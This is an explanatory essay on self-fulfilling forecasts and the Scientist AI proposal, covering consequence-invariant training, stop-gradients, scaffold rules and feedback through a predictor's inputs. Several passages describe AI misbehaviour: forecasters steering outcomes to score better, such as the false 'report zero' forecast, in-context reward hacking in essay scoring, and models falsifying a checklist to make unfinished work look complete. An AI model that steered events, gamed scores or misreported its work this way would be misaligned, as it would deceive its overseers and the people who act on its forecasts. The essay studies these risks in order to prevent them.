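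Calibration is no safer as a test. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated after doctors start using it, it has been useless for choosing treatments, because it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Their proofs show that a performatively stable model can be both accurate and harmful. They don't show how common harmful models are in practice, because they cover only a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one.

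Vaid and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals record when a model has influenced a patient's care. With that record, developers can try to estimate what would happen to a patient under each treatment, instead of predicting what will happen under the hospital's current practices. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach where feasible, but it requires either data from randomised trials or a strong assumption that the records include every important reason for choosing a treatment.

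### Language models trained on how events turned out

In 2025 and 2026, several groups used reinforcement learning to train language models on the outcomes of real events. Whether such a model could have affected those outcomes depends mainly on when it made its forecasts.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training models on about 100,000 historical questions, 10,000 of them real and the rest synthetic, with news articles from before each prediction date. A combination of seven trained models had an average squared error of 0.190 on recent questions and made a 10% return in simulated trading on the prediction market Polymarket. Because the bets were simulated, they did not affect the market price, let alone the predicted events.

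In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues also trained the model to find its own evidence. They used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and rewarded low squared error. Filters restricted its searches to information published before each question's cutoff. Calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and the average number of searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) describes replayable environments in which a model forecasts the same event on a series of dates and can keep a notebook of its beliefs from one date to the next.

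These training forecasts could not have influenced the events they predicted, because those events were already over. Every attempt at a question was scored against the same recorded answer, so the reward could favour learning to predict outcomes but not steering them. The main danger in this kind of training is leakage, where the model finds the answer in its search results. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) guarded against this by using fixed monthly collections of news to write the questions and run the searches.

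Other people's forecasts may still have influenced the outcomes in the training data. Polymarket's prices are public while a question is open, and a price can affect how voters, investors or campaigns behave. A model trained on the outcome is then learning from events that those prices may have influenced, much as a hospital model learns from patients who received treatment. Training doesn't reward the model for causing that reaction, though, because its own forecast came later.

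Live training removes this protection. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an environment in which agents forecast future events, receive a reward once the outcomes are known, and then update. This prevents leakage, but it also allows forecasts to influence outcomes if they reach people who can act on them. A forecast that stays in a training log cannot cause a bank run, but if the operator also published the forecasts or traded on them, the reward would include their effects, which Bengio and colleagues rule out in their design.

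The reward for steering could be large enough to be detectable in training. In the bank example, about 125 weeks of data on each forecast would show, at roughly two standard errors, that reporting zero scores better than reporting 12.5%. One bank would take nearly five years to supply the data for both forecasts, but a service covering 250 similar banks could collect it in one week. The effect would be much weaker for most questions, since publishing a forecast of, say, a football result or next month's rainfall does little to change the outcome.

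Developers already have a practical reason to avoid training on live outcomes, because they are slow and noisy. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, examined 150 attempts by leading AI systems at 30 open Polymarket questions. Attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. The researchers therefore trained a model on unresolved questions without using the outcomes. Another language model graded each stage of the work on its searches, use of evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes, and gave a fixed penalty for serious faults such as invented facts.

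On two benchmarks, the resulting model had the lowest average squared error of the AI systems tested. On 126 Polymarket questions it scored 0.147, compared with 0.205 for GPT-5.5 and 0.134 for the human reference. Because the grades do not depend on what happens later, this training cannot reward a forecast for changing the event. The quality of the training now depends on how hard the grader is to fool, since a forecast can be rewarded for impressing the grader.

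## How does the Scientist AI proposal keep outcomes out of training?

The Scientist AI design trains the predictor towards a mathematical target, the posterior predictive given a fixed dataset, rather than using live outcomes or a grader's opinion. Grading a forecaster's reasoning removes the reward for steering events, but the forecaster may learn to fool the grader. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues set out rules for training towards the mathematical target and prove some of their consequences. The rules specify what developers would have to achieve but leave much of the engineering open.

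### A target that later events cannot move

Bengio and colleagues write Pₙ for the ideal posterior predictive given a prior and a dataset Dₙ of n records. Training has to minimise a loss J(Q) that is zero if the predictor Q matches Pₙ on every query and positive otherwise. Once the developers have chosen the prior and the dataset, every query has one right answer, though nobody can compute it exactly. For the bank with three heavy weeks in ten, the target for week eleven stays at 10% throughout training, whatever happens at the bank that week.

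Requirement 3.36 covers the loss, the rule for updating the weights and the choice of which checkpoint to keep, because a suitable loss alone would not keep outcomes out of training. None of the three may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers, whether those effects have already happened or are only predicted or hoped for.

The supervisor who kept version B after a year of live forecasts would break this rule. So would a supervisor who released neither version, but simulated how depositors would react to each and kept the one with the lower simulated error. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) gives a reason for excluding both. A predictor trained to reduce its errors after release would have an incentive to bias its answers, for example so that engineers give it more computing power.

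The table applies the rule to some common practices.

| Practice | Allowed in the current training run? |
|---|---|
| Keeping the checkpoint that best fits the fixed dataset | Yes |
| Keeping the checkpoint whose released forecasts were most accurate | No |
| Keeping the checkpoint with the best simulated results after release | No |
| Training the predictor to answer questions about the effects of a release | Yes |
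| Adding outcomes observed after release to the dataset | No, only in a later run |

A later section asks whether the separation survives a series of runs in which each dataset includes outcomes that earlier forecasts affected.

### Released forecasts as interventions

The predictor must still be able to forecast what its own forecasts would cause. Under Requirement 3.28, it treats a released forecast as an *intervention*, written do(·). An intervention is a value that somebody sets from outside, so it is evidence about its effects but not its causes.

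Suppose a bank has hidden loan losses in 10% of weeks, and a forecaster issues a warning in 80% of those weeks and in 5% of the others. An outsider who sees a warning should raise the probability of hidden losses from 10% to 64%, because warnings are much more common when there are losses. But when estimating what would happen if the forecaster issued a warning, the probability should stay at 10%, because the warning might frighten depositors but cannot change losses that already exist. A predictor that missed this distinction could treat its own warning as evidence that the warning was right.

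The same requirement prevents any training signal from passing back through a released forecast. In the bank example, where publishing p makes heavy withdrawals happen at a rate of 0.05 + 0.6p, training might simulate the depositors' reaction and score the forecast on the simulated result. If the training update accounts for how the forecast changed that result, it rewards steering just as live scoring does. To remove that reward, the training program has to treat the reaction as fixed.

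Programmers can do this with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction that passes a number on unchanged but makes the training program treat it as a constant. Bengio and colleagues describe a loss that uses one:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Q_past is the predictor's answers about the dataset, the causes of its records and the mechanisms that explain them. Q_future is its answers about later events, including the effects of releasing forecasts. J_past fits the explanations to the records. J_future makes the forecasts agree with those explanations, but the stop-gradient, sg, prevents it from adjusting the explanations.

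For example, the predictor may have learned from the records that depositors react with a strength of 0.6, yet answer that publishing a forecast of 20% would lead to heavy withdrawals 20% of the time. With a strength of 0.6, the answer should be 17%. Training could remove the inconsistency by lowering the answer to 17% or by raising the estimated strength to 0.75. The stop-gradient allows only the change to the answer, so the estimated strength still comes from the records.

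The construction assumes that future events share their causal mechanisms with past ones. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether it meets their formal definition of invariance, which the next part explains. There is also a practical difficulty if one network produces both forecasts and explanations. Adjusting the forecasts changes weights that the explanations also use, so the explanations may shift too, and developers would need to measure by how much.

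Training can reward a network for steering outcomes even when no gradient is computed through them. The population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested did so by copying the networks that scored well. The rule that keeps outcomes out of training therefore also has to cover the choice of which network to keep.

### Invariance under relabelled futures

Requirement 3.36 restricts what a training program may contain. Bengio and colleagues also define *consequence-invariance*, a mathematical property of predictors. The definition uses futures that the prior treats as equally likely.

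Suppose a regulator will toss a fair coin next month to decide which of two banks to inspect, Northern if it lands heads or Southern if it lands tails. We can pair each possible history in which the coin lands heads with an equally likely one that has the same past but in which it lands tails. A relabelling swaps the two histories in each pair, so "the regulator inspects Northern" becomes "the regulator inspects Southern", and everything that follows from the inspection changes to match. The past and the prior probabilities stay the same.

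A predictor is consequence-invariant if no relabelling of this kind changes its answers. With σ for the relabelling, this means

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x).

In the example, a predictor that has information only about the past must give the two inspections the same probability.

The ideal posterior always has this property, which is Proposition 5.3 of the paper. The proof takes four steps:

1. By definition, Pₙ(σy | σx) is the prior probability of σy, σx and Dₙ together, divided by the prior probability of σx and Dₙ together.
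2. The dataset lies in the past, which the relabelling leaves alone. Dₙ and σDₙ are therefore the same event, and σDₙ can take the place of Dₙ in the fraction.
3. Every event in the fraction is now a relabelled one. The prior gives a relabelled event the same probability as the original, so removing σ everywhere does not change the fraction.
4. The result is the prior probability of y, x and Dₙ together, divided by that of x and Dₙ, which is Pₙ(y | x).

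Suppose the records have a prior probability of 2%, and the records followed by heads and the records followed by tails have 1% each. Dividing each 1% by 2% gives each inspection result a posterior probability of 50%.

An invariant predictor is not necessarily accurate, since one that answers 50% to every question is also invariant. Developers cannot expect a half-trained network to be invariant, because its errors will favour some futures by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the training process to be invariant. The probability that an update turns one predictor into another must stay the same when both predictors are relabelled in the same way.

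Bengio and colleagues argue that a loss which rewards effects would fail this requirement. For example, a loss might favour one of two predictors that fit the dataset equally well because releasing it makes the first of two equally likely futures more probable. If a relabelling swaps the two futures, that loss has to favour the other predictor, whereas an invariant loss would give both predictors the same scores as before. Exactly how the formal property relates to Requirement 3.36 remains an open question. They also acknowledge that the property would be difficult to certify by observing how a system behaves.

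### Steering a random walk with accurate forecasts

In Example 5.6 of the paper, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. Before each step, the system publishes a forecast of the probability that the number will go up. If the forecast is between 25% and 75%, the number then goes up with that probability. (The printed formula reverses the inequality, but the surrounding text requires this version.) Every forecast in that range is correct once published, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one to another.

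A forecaster could use this freedom to bring the number to 10 by publishing 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. The number would rise by half a unit per step on average and first reach 10 after about 20 steps. An auditor would find the forecasts perfectly calibrated.

Consequence-invariance rules this forecaster out. Consider a relabelling that exchanges up and down by reversing the random noise and replacing every published forecast with one minus itself. It preserves the prior if the prior treats all published forecasts as equally likely. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

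Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z).

The forecaster that steers towards 10 publishes 75% when the number is 5. To be invariant, it would have to publish 25% when the number is −5, but it publishes 75% there too. When the number is zero, an invariant predictor can publish only 50%.

An invariant predictor can still push the number if it does so symmetrically. For example, it could push the number towards 10 when it is positive and towards −10 when it is negative, moving it away from zero without favouring either direction. Invariance would give no protection if both ends were harmful.

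Bengio and colleagues state two limits. Zero is its own mirror image, so an invariant predictor may pull the number back to zero from both sides. The strength of the protection also depends on how many relabellings map the target to other outcomes that do not overlap with it and that the system's queries can describe. On the line, 10 has only −10 as its counterpart. In a variant where the number moves around a ring from a random starting position, an invariant predictor cannot drive it towards any particular position.

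Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many counterparts real events have. A bank run, for example, has no obvious counterpart, because a calm week differs from it in causes, effects and probability. Relabelling the underlying noise would map the run to an equally likely set of futures, but perhaps no query could describe that set.

The protection also depends on the prior. If the prior gave probability 1 to the system publishing the forecasts that lead to 10, the ideal posterior would give those same forecasts and would still count as invariant.

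### New evidence and the choice of what to publish

The predictor receives new evidence, such as this week's withdrawals or a news report, through query-time conditioning, as part of the condition x in Q(y | x). Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to be *stateless*, meaning its answer depends only on the current query and it keeps no writable memory between queries. The scaffold therefore has to attach last week's figures again whenever a new query needs them.

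New documents need the same preparation as training records. If a newspaper reports that the bank has lost a billion dollars, the scaffold enters the fact that the newspaper reported this on a certain date, and the predictor estimates whether the report is true. The scaffold may run searches and other tools when they reduce the error on the current query. If a trained component chooses the searches, its training must reward a closer match to the posterior and not any effect on the world. The scaffold may also attach a history of earlier queries, which lets the system carry information forward even though the predictor cannot. Some of that information may concern events that earlier answers affected.

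When publishing a forecast would change the event, the scaffold has to decide what to publish. Bengio and colleagues ask for a forecast that the predictor would still give after accounting for its publication. With R for the released forecast, the condition is

q = Q(y | x, do(R = q)).

In the bank example, the solution is 12.5%. The scaffold can find it by starting at 5%, asking the predictor how often weeks would be heavy if the system published that forecast, and repeating the question with each new answer. This produces the same sequence of forecasts as yearly refitting, but it takes nine queries instead of nine years, and no depositor reads the intermediate forecasts.

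In Oesterheld and colleagues' newspaper example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, so accuracy cannot determine which to publish. Under Requirement 5.19, such choices are made by explicit, audited criteria in the scaffold's code. An acceptable rule would be to publish the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of a specified harm, which is 10% if the harm is a bank run. The system is then steering the outcome, but people can read and change the rule, which would be very hard with a preference hidden in a network's weights.

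Some events have no self-consistent forecast. In the earlier example, the regulator lends to the bank whenever the forecast probability of heavy withdrawals is at least 50%, and withdrawals are always heavy without the loan and never heavy with it. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to publish the forecast that comes closest to consistency. Here that is 50%, which triggers the loan and is wrong by 50 percentage points. Publishing two conditional forecasts, 100% without the loan and 0% with it, would be more useful because both stay correct whatever the regulator does.

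The scaffold can also withhold an answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor might give the steps a 55% chance of working. If releasing that number had a 30% chance of causing serious harm, the scaffold would return no prediction.

### What the safety theorem bounds

Even with an honest target, training might produce a harmful network before it gets close to that target. Theorem 5.26 limits the probability of this. Bengio and colleagues fix a harmful event and call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers. They then sort all predictors into bands with similar loss. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

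probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among networks with random starting weights. Training can multiply the share in any band by at most C. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof is short because the overall probability is a weighted average over the bands, and no band's share can exceed C × R. Showing that C and R are small is harder. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but do not prove it.

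The proposal's argument about R is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In its example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require it to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, all in the dangerous direction. If these 10,000 errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the probability of all of them would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

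Bengio and colleagues call the number illustrative, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But real errors are often far from independent. A network that underestimates the danger of one kind of reply will probably do so with every user, so a single flaw could cause thousands of errors. In the paper's appendix, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that dangerous networks could be much more common if the changes that produce harmful errors have little effect on a network's loss.

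The argument about C depends on keeping outcomes out of training. Without a reward for effects, training can favour dangerous networks only if danger happens to correlate with something it does reward, such as a good fit to the data. The rarity of a behaviour offers little protection if training rewards it, as an example from Bengio shows. If only one Go move in 100 is good enough at each turn, a random player has a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance of making 100 good moves in a row. Yet Go programs win routinely because their training rewards winning.

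Nobody can currently calculate C or R. Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The paper also gives a weaker result that does not depend on the argument about C. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so the guarded system becomes safe if the ideal posterior would be safe behind the same guardrail. But the ideal posterior might not be safe there. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of a bank run by 0.3 or more. Ten answers that each raise them by 0.2 would all pass. If their effects added up, they would raise the chance of a run from 1% to about 7%.

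The theorem also covers only danger caused by the predictor's departures from the ideal posterior. It does not address deliberate misuse, interactions between predictors, or hazards that the posterior itself does not identify for lack of data.

### Does ignoring its own influence make a predictor less accurate?

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues considered how a system that only answers questions might behave like an agent. People act on its answers, so its answers can affect the world. If training rewarded long-term accuracy, making the world more predictable would be a good strategy. When each of several forecasts would come true if the system gave it, even a system that only tried to be accurate would in effect choose which one happened.

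That version also had a fixed dataset and no memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues warned that feeding the system's own outputs and new observations back into its next query could turn it into an agent. They also wanted every query to have a single correct answer, so that no hidden process in the network could choose among several. A query conditioned on an impossible event has no correct answer, because the formula for its conditional probability divides zero by zero. The guardrail would reject these queries and could also reject extremely improbable ones.

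The two versions differ most in how they handle a forecast's own influence. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the answer has no effect, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately. For the bank, this gives a 5% probability of heavy withdrawals. Such a forecast cannot be a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the assumption is usually false because people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. If the bank publishes the 5% forecast, heavy withdrawals occur in 8% of weeks. Such errors are likely to be larger for more influential forecasters.

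Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design addresses this objection by having the predictor forecast its own influence but not rewarding the predictor for that influence. The predictor estimates what would follow from each possible announcement, so the scaffold can publish an accurate forecast of 12.5%. The guardrail still uses the no-influence question for its baseline, which is the risk of harm if the system gives no answer.

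This reply seems right in principle, but it requires good estimates of how people react. Those estimates come from a fixed dataset that may contain few cases of people reacting to a similar system. If the predictor estimates the strength of the depositors' reaction at 0.3 when it is really 0.6, the scaffold will publish 7.1%, but 9.3% of weeks will be heavy. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. This would help the predictor learn what an intervention is, though it might reveal little about how depositors behave in a real crisis.

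A forecaster can score better by steering outcomes, as the false forecast of zero did in the bank example. The design also gives up that advantage, so a company that trained its forecaster on live results could advertise a more accurate product, even if its forecasts were less honest.

### Objections to the design as a whole

A predictor that never acts may have trouble learning what causes what, since several causal explanations can fit the same observations. But its dataset can include experiments people have already done. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues also describe a cycle in which the system suggests informative experiments, people perform them, and the results are added to the dataset. The predictor can thus learn from experiments without receiving a reward for their results. It will learn more slowly than a system that experiments and updates continuously, and it should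 remain uncertain about interventions nobody has tried.

Requests for plans are harder to handle. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the same proposal that asking for a plan likely to succeed could bring back some of the dangers of an agent, because such plans may resemble those of a reward-maximising system. For example, the plan most likely to cure a disease might include acquiring a great deal of money and computing power. Consequence-invariant training would not prevent this, since a prediction that the plan would work could be correct, so the guardrail would have to detect the harm.

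Another concern is that the posterior could favour a theory in which a hidden agent produced the data, and that the predictor would then behave like that agent. Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that such theories need longer descriptions, so the prior makes them much less probable. Bengio and colleagues added in 2026 that a posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being one, much as a detective can understand a criminal. If a hidden-agent theory became probable, the predictor should assign a high probability to the harm the agent would cause, and the guardrail would withhold more answers.

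This reply applies to the ideal posterior, but a trained network could still contain a process that distorts its answers. The design makes such a process easier to detect by requiring the predictor to reason in ordinary-language statements that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network may hold information it cannot express this way, so the problem is only partly solved.

A fixed dataset can still be biased. Someone could choose the records or the prior so that honest forecasts lead to a result they want, even if training follows every rule. Bengio and colleagues require the prior and the data to be neutral, but they do not analyze deliberate manipulation of them.

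The biggest practical question is whether anyone can build a competitive system this way. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents the paper as a safety case, but the argument concerns a system that does not yet exist. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, were still building the honest AI. LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, while companies that train on outcomes have far more money and already sell very capable models.

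Bengio and colleagues do not want to start from an existing language model, because such models learn by imitating people and may pick up human goals. But they suggest that an experiment could fine-tune one with the Scientist AI objective on suitably prepared data. Comparing the result with the original model would give some evidence on whether the method improves honesty and reasoning, well before anyone could afford to train a full system from scratch.

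## How can a frozen predictor's influence return through the evidence it is given?

Consequence-invariant training stops the effects of released forecasts from shaping the weights, but those effects can still reach the network through its input. For example, a service publishes a forecast, depositors react to it, the banks' records show the reaction, and the scaffold attaches those records to the next query.

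Suppose a service publishes one forecast each Monday for 1,000 similar banks, and depositors react as before, so that publishing a forecast p makes withdrawals heavy at a rate of 0.05 + 0.6p. The first forecast is 5%, and about 80 banks have heavy withdrawals that week, so a frozen network that repeats the latest observed rate forecasts 8% next. The network's weights never change, but its forecasts follow the same path as under yearly refitting and come within 0.1 percentage points of 12.5% in nine weeks instead of nine years.

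The speed of this loop depends on how the network uses the record. If the network gives every past week equal weight, its forecast moves more slowly, because each new week is a smaller share of the record, and reaches only about 11.5% after a year. A network that also receives its past forecasts could be faster. In the first two weeks, a forecast of 5% led to a rate of 8%, and a forecast of 8% led to 9.8%. If the relation is a straight line, each extra point in the forecast raises the rate of heavy weeks by 0.6 points, and the network can solve for 12.5% in the third week. In practice it would need more data, because chance moves the weekly share by almost a point.

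### When updating becomes steering

Every forecast in this loop may be the network's best estimate from the evidence, even though its earlier forecasts helped produce that evidence. The loop becomes steering when the choice of forecast depends on the score it will receive or on the outcome somebody prefers.

The table shows what follows each forecast on average.

| Published forecast | Share of heavy weeks | Average squared error |
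|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.109 |
| 8% | 9.8% | 0.089 |
| 5% | 8% | 0.075 |
| 0% | 5% | 0.050 |

If the scaffold attaches the forecasts and the shares of heavy weeks, it supplies plain observations, which point to 12.5%. If it attaches the forecasts and their errors instead, it supplies the forecaster's own scores, and a network that continued the trend towards better scores would publish a false forecast of 0%.

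Even if the scores are left out, the network could calculate them from the forecasts and outcomes. The result therefore also depends on how the network was trained to use its input and on what the query is. Training a network to approximate the posterior predictive does not teach it to look for the forecast with the lowest error. A language model trained to earn high marks might look for that forecast, especially if the prompt includes an instruction to improve on its last result.

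Honest updating can also lead to a bad outcome. In Oesterheld and colleagues' newspaper example, forecasts of a bank run that follow the observed frequency climb towards 90% once one of them exceeds 60%. A person could therefore make a bank run likely by planting an alarming rumour in a single query, even if later queries omit it.

### Do fixed language models optimise the scores in their input?

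Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied a loop in which a fixed language model receives its own scores. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of GPT-3.5, the judge, scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay. The two copies repeated this five times, with earlier drafts and comments in their input. Three people also scored each draft using the same rubric, and nobody saw more than one draft from the same sequence.

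The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that received each draft without its history gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the loop, not simply from using a language model as a judge. When the author and the judge received different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 had a smaller gap, and human scores for its drafts rose in later rounds.

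Pan and colleagues also describe a concurrent study by a different group, whose lead author is also named Pan. In that experiment, which used simulated people, a language model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. This is closer to the bank's situation because the model was revising its output to get a public reaction, and the revisions had a harmful side effect that the score did not measure.

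Feedback can also lead a fixed model to behaviour that it almost never shows in a single attempt. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) used a task in which a model could earn a high reward only by falsifying a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When the researchers showed the model its reward after each attempt and asked it to reflect, it falsified the checklist in 2% of runs. More capable models did so more often, in up to 97% of runs.

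Cheating was the only way to earn a high reward, so these figures don't show how often a model would cheat when honest work could also earn one. They do show that testing single answers can miss what the same weights will do after several rounds of feedback. Greater capability made this problem worse, although it reduced the inflation of essay scores. A more capable model may be harder to fool with a bad essay but also better at finding loopholes.

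Researchers disagree about how much of the change comes from the scores. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue that language models can carry out a form of reinforcement learning within their input. They gave GPT-4.1 puzzles that required combining four numbers to make 24. For each new attempt, the input included all the previous attempts and their scores, which GPT-4.1 itself had assigned by judging whether each step could still lead to 24. After 50 rounds the model had solved 90% of the puzzles, compared with 49% for repeated independent attempts. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the scores.

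In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave six models programming problems along with earlier attempts labelled with true, reversed or random scores. They found that the scores had very little effect. Across 360 combinations of model and problem, the earlier attempts with true scores failed to help in 213. They helped in another 133, but reversed or random scores worked at least as well. True scores gave the best result in only 14.

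The models mostly copied earlier attempts. When Qwen-3.5-9B worked without any history, 16.3% of its programs happened to match one of ten stored attempts. When its input included those attempts without scores, 34.3% matched. Adding true scores lowered the share to 30.5%, and labelling every attempt a failure lowered it only to about 27%. The model repeated the best attempt more often when it was moved to the end of the list (13.2%, up from 3.0%), while reversing that attempt's score changed the rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

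These results may not conflict, because the two groups used different models, tasks and instructions. Song and colleagues told the model when to try something new and when to build on its best attempts. Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion weights, so their results are weak evidence that today's strongest models would ignore scores. Both findings are reasons to be careful about giving a forecaster its own history. The scores may encourage steering if they have an effect, and even if they don't, the network may repeat old forecasts because they are in its input. None of these experiments involved forecasts that changed real events, so the size of either effect in forecasting is unknown.

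### Mistaking one's own output for evidence

A network can also treat its own output as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. In its simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. When the model observes the expert opening box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. But if the model picks a box itself, with no information about where the prize is, and treats that choice like one of the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize in whichever box it picked, although the true probability is still 50%.

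The same thing can happen with warnings about banks. Let half the banks in some group be fragile, and let all past "high risk" notices have come from insiders, who issued them for 80% of fragile banks and 20% of sound ones. One notice from an insider raises the probability that a bank is fragile from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

Now the network writes a notice about a bank it has no information on, and the scaffold puts the notice in the next query as an ordinary record. Each notice multiplies the odds by four, so the network's estimate rises from 50% to 80% after the first notice and to 94% after a second. If the scaffold marks the notices as interventions, and the network has learned what the mark means, the estimate stays at 50%.

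The error reinforces itself if the network writes notices at the rate it predicts for an insider. The chance of its first notice is 50%. After one notice, the chance of another is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and after two it is 76%. Over many rounds, the network comes to assign almost all probability either to the bank being fragile or to it being sound. The first few notices, which were random, largely determine which conclusion it reaches, and it is right only half the time.

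Real outcomes do not necessarily correct a model that mistakes its own choices for evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model had learned from an expert who chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

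Six runs is a small sample, but the difference follows from the odds. The expert chose the best machine six times as often as any other, so choosing a machine counted as 6-to-1 evidence that it was better than any particular alternative. A failure to pay out counted as only 3-to-1 evidence against it, so each unsuccessful choice doubled the odds in favour of that machine.

Mistakenly treating an uninformed notice as evidence matters much less when other evidence is strong. If a bank is already 99% likely to be fragile based on its audited accounts, the mistake raises that probability only to 99.7%.

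### What an intervention mark can and cannot fix

Marking a notice with do(·) helps only if the network has learned to treat marked and unmarked notices differently. Three yes-or-no entries can form 8 histories, or 64 if each entry may also be marked. Ortega and colleagues propose training the network alongside an expert. The network predicts the expert's next choice and makes its own, and then the expert shows what she would have done. Training scores only the prediction of the expert's choice, so the network's own choice never counts as a correct answer.

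This method needs an expert who can respond to whatever situation the network gets into. Records of past experts are generally not enough, because they omit the private information behind the experts' choices. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from such records alone as an open problem, and the problem matters for Scientist AI, which learns from a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues suggest generating marked training examples from parts of the causal models that the system considers.

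The mark can also discard information. If the network wrote its notice after reading the bank's accounts, the notice reflects those accounts. A later query that contains the marked notice but not the accounts loses that evidence, so the scaffold should attach the accounts again instead of relying on the network's earlier conclusion.

A forecast can easily lose the mark identifying its source once it leaves the system. A newspaper may report that analysts consider the bank risky without saying that its source was the network's notice. If a search returned three such articles and the network treated each as a separate insider's warning, its estimate would rise from 50% to 98%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that forecasting systems can also find and copy market prices. If the traders had read the system's own forecast, the price would partly repeat it.

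The Scientist AI design records each article as a claim with a source and a date, which makes such echoes easier to detect. If the scaffold also supplies the date of the notice, the predictor can consider whether the notice caused the articles. It may still be hard to tell a journalist who copied the notice from one who investigated the bank independently.

### Logs, memory and situational awareness

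The Scientist AI predictor is stateless, but a scaffold that attaches a log of earlier queries and answers gives the whole system a memory. The predictor's next answer can then depend on everything in the log.

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn such a system into an agent, perhaps by accident. The user repeatedly asks what an agent would do to reach some goal, and ordinary code carries out the answers. Adding new observations to each query could then give the system situational awareness, or information about what it is and its place in the world. Bengio and colleagues worry that a system with a persistent state can keep track of a goal from one query to the next.

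This warning does not apply equally to all new evidence. A log of the network's forecasts, their scores and the operator's plans to replace the network contains a great deal of information about it, while a table of last week's withdrawals contains almost none. The content of a query therefore seems to matter more for situational awareness than how recent it is.

Bengio and colleagues warn that even without a log, a hidden process in the network might infer its situation from clues in the query. They suggest leaving all references to the AI out of the query. Where that is impossible, the user can stipulate in it that the AI is disconnected from the world. But if the query includes both a stipulation that the system has never affected anything and records of a panic that its forecast caused, it contradicts itself and has no single correct answer. It is safer to stipulate only that the current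 answer will have no effect.

A memory can also bring back influence through selection. If a scaffold stores notes on how to forecast withdrawals and deletes those whose published forecasts scored worst, the instruction "always report zero" would survive, because reporting zero calms depositors and lowers the error. The weights are still frozen, but live results now select part of what determines the answers. An operator who wants to keep outcomes out of selection has to apply the same rule to stored notes and prompts as to checkpoints.

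### Who chooses the evidence?

In many forecasting systems, language models select most of what the forecaster reads. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. A language model writes five search queries, and a program finds the 20 articles that best match them and the original question. The model then rates the articles for relevance, summarises the best ones, and makes five forecasts, of which the system reports the median. An article that repeats the system's earlier warning would probably get a high relevance rating because it is about the subject of the question.

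Such feedback would be hard to notice in a single forecast. When the researchers ran one of these systems twice on the same evidence, its probabilities differed by an average of six percentage points, and 12% of its answers flipped. The first step of the bank's loop, from 5% to 8%, would be too small to distinguish from that variation. The researchers also gave the systems five balanced articles per question as a placebo, because any relevant article may move a forecast. An operator needs a similar comparison to measure an echo.

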